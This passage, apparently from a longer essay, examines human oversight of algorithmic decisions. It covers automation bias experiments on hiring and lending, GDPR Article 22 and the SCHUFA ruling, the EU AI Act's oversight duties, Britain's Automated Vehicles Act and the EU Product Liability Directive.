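In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that never changes a sentence is useless. His objection is slightly too strong, because a score could change the sentence in a few close cases without determining the rest. But the court's rule requires judges to control how much weight they give the score, and research suggests that people can't do this reliably.

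Critics who say that oversight makes bad tools look safe rely on examples like these, which don't show how many agencies would have dropped a tool if no human had been available to oversee it. Sele and Chugunova's experiment gives the critics some support, since people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its output.

### Proving that oversight works

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, an agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In cases between these two, people should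 decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

An agency that wants people and software to work together would then have to test the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. After that, it would publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

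This proposal would have exposed the flaw in many of the arrangements in earlier sections, because agencies would have had to check whether reviewers catch mistakes before promising that they do. But it puts the whole burden of proof on the new tool. An agency whose officials make slow or biased decisions unaided can continue without proving anything, even though Green accepts that algorithms sometimes predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. A fairer rule would compare the new arrangement with the officials' current record. A city council may also be no better than a detective at judging an algorithm, although it can ask for evidence and spend months considering it.

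Other researchers think organisations can make oversight work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They would divide the work, so that a radiologist might correct one patient's report while a developer looks for a decline in accuracy over thousands of scans and a compliance officer enforces the rules. This division matters for detecting discrimination, which may be visible only across many cases. An official who reads one refusal cannot tell from it that the software refuses women more often than men.

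Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that the main danger is an organisation giving overseers the responsibility to prevent harm without the means. Their framework is a plan for building oversight, so it doesn't meet his demand for evidence that oversight works.

### Do overseers correct discriminatory output?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Another 528 people had acted as applicants, adding up numbers for five minutes and playing a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals then chose one applicant from each pair, either to hire for the adding task or to lend to, and earned more if that applicant did well.

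About a third of the professionals decided without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

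The professionals followed both kinds of AI equally often, so the warning had little apparent effect. Those who worked alone favoured women. The fair AI removed this bias but didn't reduce discrimination by nationality. The generic AI led the professionals to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians.

The professionals often went against the grades, choosing even an applicant with a much higher grade only about 55 percent of the time. An overseer who ignores a system in many cases can therefore still pass on its bias, because the system influences enough of their other decisions. The professionals also had biases of their own, with Germans tending to prefer German applicants and Italians tending to prefer Italian ones. The AI neither strengthened nor weakened the effect of these preferences.

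In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. Only 13 people took part in the interviews and workshops, but their answers suggest that a bank can't rely on its staff to resist a discriminatory system that makes it money. In the experiment, most participants would have earned more by following either AI, including the discriminatory one.

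The researchers work for the European Commission, which had proposed a law that relies on human oversight to protect people's rights. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study with a more extreme result. People chose candidates from different racial groups equally often without AI, but with advice from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time.

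Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that the recruiters handled over 27 months. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could work through the list and then search the database, or skip the list and only search. The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men, so a result of 1 means that men and women had the same chance of being contacted.

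| How the candidates were chosen | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| By the software alone (hypothetical) | 0.70 |
| By recruiters, from the software's list | 0.79 |
| By recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| By recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

If recruiters contacted 100 of every 1,000 men in the database, they would contact about 70 of every 1,000 women by following the software, and 85 by using the list and then searching. The recruiters reduced the gap by about half.

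These figures can't prove that combining people and software caused the improvement. The recruiters decided when to use the list, based partly on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the two sets of vacancies may differ. Kaya and Bogers also don't know whom the employers hired, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

The recruiters may have done better than Gaudeul's professionals because they could search the same database themselves and find people the software had missed. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, which made it harder for recruiters to act on their own prejudices. Neither explanation is certain, but both suggest that what an employer lets an overseer see and do matters more than telling her that a system is biased.

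### The right to put one's case to a human

The best-known restriction on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan can qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents.

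When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. This gives people a legal right to the kind of conversation the woman trapped in the rubble could have with her rescuer. If software turns down an applicant because it has her age wrong, she can tell someone at the bank, who must consider what she says. The loan experiment described earlier suggests that people value this chance to object.

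Green finds rights to later human intervention weak because the applicant has to know about them and use them after the decision has already harmed her, and because the reviewer may be bad at spotting the software's mistakes. The second problem is less serious when the applicant can speak to the reviewer. A reviewer can spot a mistake much more easily when the applicant has just explained that she is 43, not 13, than when the reviewer has only the score.

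Article 22 gives applicants a right to be heard only when a decision is automated, so they lose this right if a clerk makes the decision, even quickly and badly. A bank could have a clerk approve every automated refusal and then argue that it doesn't have to hear applicants. European data protection authorities have tried to close this loophole with guidance, quoted by Green, that requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

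### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she said was wrong. The company described its method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

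If that argument had succeeded, the woman would have had no way to get the score explained. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have been outside Article 22. The court prevented this by ruling that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

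Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that under this ruling it doesn't matter whether the person at the end of the process has formal and substantive power to decide. The court examined the whole process of granting a loan to see what decided the result. Article 22 still applies if a clerk could refuse to follow the score but almost never does.

It is less clear how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. The compliant clerk in the earlier example confirmed 95 percent of the software's flags, which is probably enough. The sceptical clerk confirmed 70 percent, and a court could decide either way. Agreement is also an imperfect sign of influence, as it was in Douer and Meyer's measure, and a careful clerk should not have to overrule a good score now and then to prove that she decides for herself. A better test would be whether she overrules the score when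 the file contains strong evidence against it.

The ruling still allows credit scores under the exceptions in Article 22. Its main effect is to make the company that calculated the score responsible too. SCHUFA can no longer avoid the rules on automated decisions merely by pointing to a person at the bank.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the overseer's job more directly. It divides the work between the "provider", who develops the system, and the "deployer", who uses it. The main duties concern "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and many in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a targeting tool like Lavender.

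Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover some of the four conditions for fair blame much better than others.

| Condition | What the provider must build | What the deployer must supply |
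|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A system whose limits the overseer can understand and whose output she can interpret | Competence and training |
| Power | A way to ignore, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system | Authority |
| Time | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement beyond "support" |
| Independence | Features that help her stay aware of automation bias | No explicit protection from quotas or penalties |

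The Act's gaps are where operators such as NaviHealth's case managers most needed help. A regulator could sensibly interpret "necessary support" as enough time to review each case, since an operator with only 20 seconds can make little use of their authority. But the Act doesn't specify this, and a company facing a fine would argue for a narrower reading.

Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers who consider this disproportionate can exempt the police and border authorities. Two checks would help in a case like Detroit's only if the second person examined the match without relying on the first person's judgment.

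These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit. An amending law that came into force six days before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review. Providers and deployers that break them can then be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

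### Can a law make people aware of their own bias?

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They welcome the attention to psychology but doubt the rule will do much good in its present form.

One problem is that Article 14's provision on automation bias applies only to the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions. How readily people defer to a machine also depends on the workload, the training and the atmosphere in the office, which the deployer controls, but the deployer's duties in Article 26 don't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must deal with the causes they control. This is a reasonable interpretation, since a duty to supply competent overseers would mean little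 if the deployer could then overwhelm them with cases.

Being aware of a bias also may not reduce it. A provider might think it enough to show an on-screen notice warning people not to rely too much on the system, but the warning in Gaudeul's experiment had little effect. A smaller caseload could reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, yet Article 14 mentions only awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the Act's requirement of "effective" oversight to include measures that make the bias less likely.

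If the law punishes providers only when people trust a system too much, providers have a reason to design it so that people trust it too little. People may then interfere too much with a good system, as the weaker factory inspectors did in Douer and Meyer's experiment.

Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce. An overseer who approves one wrong result may have deferred to the machine or independently reached the same conclusion. Psychologists usually detect automation bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, but a court can rarely repeat the overseer's work that way. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the system's records, including how long the overseer spent on each decision.

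People sometimes disagree about what the right decision was. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the software invites four men and three women to interview. The women's success rate is 75 percent of the men's. If the provider has set a minimum of 80 percent for fairness, the result fails that standard. The overseer may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on fixed percentages than on context. The numbers are also so small that inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Someone who reviewed 50 such rounds could judge the software's fairness much better than someone who oversees one.

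The Act also makes an exception for some systems on the high-risk list if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human decision. Laux and Ruschemeier object that, because of automation bias, a supporting tool can end up determining the decision, and that no authority checks the provider's judgment in advance. But a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, so credit scoring can't qualify for the exception.

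They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and perhaps include a checklist of causes and remedies. Ideally, they would have providers test how people use each system, as Green wants agencies to do, but they think legislators will consider this too expensive to require for every high-risk system. They also warn that a bank can meet every requirement of the AI Act and still make a decision that counts as automated under Article 22, for example if the score steers a well-trained clerk in nearly every case.

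AI agents raise a further difficulty because Article 14 seems to assume that an overseer has identifiable points at which to step in. Baum and colleagues argue that setting an agent's rules in advance can count as oversight under the article. This may meet part of the requirement, but the overseer must also be able to stop a high-risk system while it is running.

### Britain's user-in-charge

The AI Act tries to make a person a better overseer, whereas Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to work without one. The government can authorise a car under the 2024 Act only if it can drive itself safely and legally while nobody is watching the car or the road in order to intervene. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers.

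Some authorised cars will need a person for part of the journey. While the car drives itself, this person is the "user-in-charge", who is in a position to take control but isn't controlling the car. She is immune from offences that arise from how the car is driven, such as speeding or running a red light.

The "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for keeping the car safe and law-abiding. A regulator can investigate an incident, order the company to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company isn't convicted of the driving offence that a human would have committed, but it commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information. The penalty is heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. An injured person can normally claim from the car's insurer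 under a 2018 law, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the company.

Despite the immunity, the user-in-charge keeps most of a driver's other duties. She needs a licence and insurance, and she can't be drunk, because she may have to drive. She is also responsible for things like tolls and where she leaves the car.

The most important limit concerns the handover. When she needs to take over, the car must issue a "transition demand", a signal that she can notice and that gives her enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely during that period. If she hasn't responded by the end of it, she loses her immunity, but the car must also be able to deal with her failure to respond, for example by stopping safely.

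The British rules would not have excused Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash. Uber's car needed someone to watch the road, so it could not have been authorised and she would not have been a user-in-charge. The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* would also have remained an ordinary driver. The Act allows both cars that need human supervision and cars that don't, but it distinguishes clearly between them and bans marketing that could confuse drivers about which kind they have.

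This distinction fits the four conditions well. A person told she may read a book can't fairly answer for a hazard she didn't see, and the company that designed the software had years to prepare for it. But the immunity is broader than fair blame requires. Suppose a user-in-charge looks up, sees a child in front of the car, has time to brake, and does nothing. She would deserve moral blame, yet she seems to commit no driving offence. The justification is practical. If she had a duty to intervene whenever she noticed a danger, a prosecutor could ask why she hadn't noticed it, and she would have to watch the road again. People who grab the wheel unnecessarily can also cause crashes.

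The handover may be the weak point, because Bainbridge's argument applies even more to someone who has been reading for an hour than to someone who has been watching. If the handover period is too short, the Act will leave people open to blame in the difficult part of the journey after protecting them during the easy part. The requirement that a car be able to cope when nobody takes over is therefore important.

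In June 2025 the government said that pilots of driverless taxi and bus services could begin in spring 2026, and that it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### When software is a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes the designer automatically compensate people for some injuries the software causes. None of the EU rules described so far does this. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer buys it on a device or uses it online. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

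An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These rules could make doctors less likely to become the liability sinks that Lawton and colleagues described, but not in England, because Britain has left the EU.

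Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to a victim isn't reduced when a defect and another person's mistake, such as a careless overseer's, together cause an injury. A software company owes an injured patient the same amount even if the radiologist should have noticed the error, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards. A victim's own carelessness can still reduce what she receives.

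The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and cover only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. An applicant who loses a flat because software wrongly refused her a loan can't claim for that loss alone, and nobody can claim for discrimination alone. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

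### Who owes what

| Law | Designer | Deployer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Bound by it if its score effectively decides the case | Must have a legal ground for an automated decision and normally let people put their case to a human | No personal duties |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Must build a system that people can oversee | Must choose, train, authorise and support the overseer | No personal duties unless she is also the deployer |
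| Automated Vehicles Act | Must keep the car safe and answer to the regulator | Often the car's owner, who must insure it | Must be fit to drive and respond to a handover |
| Product Liability Directive | Must compensate for defects without proof of fault | Normally liable only if it substantially modifies the product | Her mistake doesn't reduce the victim's claim against the designer |

Suppose that in 2029 an AI system at an EU hospital misses a bleed on a brain scan, and a radiologist accepts its result after looking at the scan for ten seconds. The hospital had never trained her to use the system and gave her twice as many scans as she could read. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, because she is supposed to make her own diagnosis from the scan, though the SCHUFA ruling makes this less certain if radiologists there almost always accept the AI's result. Under the AI Act, a regulator could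 fine the hospital for the missing training and perhaps for the workload, but the fine wouldn't go to the patient. The patient could claim compensation from the manufacturer if the software was defective, though one missed bleed wouldn't prove a defect, since even a good system misses some.

The patient could also sue the radiologist or her employer for negligence under national law. The AI Act gives the radiologist no protection like that which the British Act gives the user-in-charge. The radiologist could use the hospital's breach of Article 26 as evidence that she had neither the training nor the time to do better, and the court would decide whether that excuses her.
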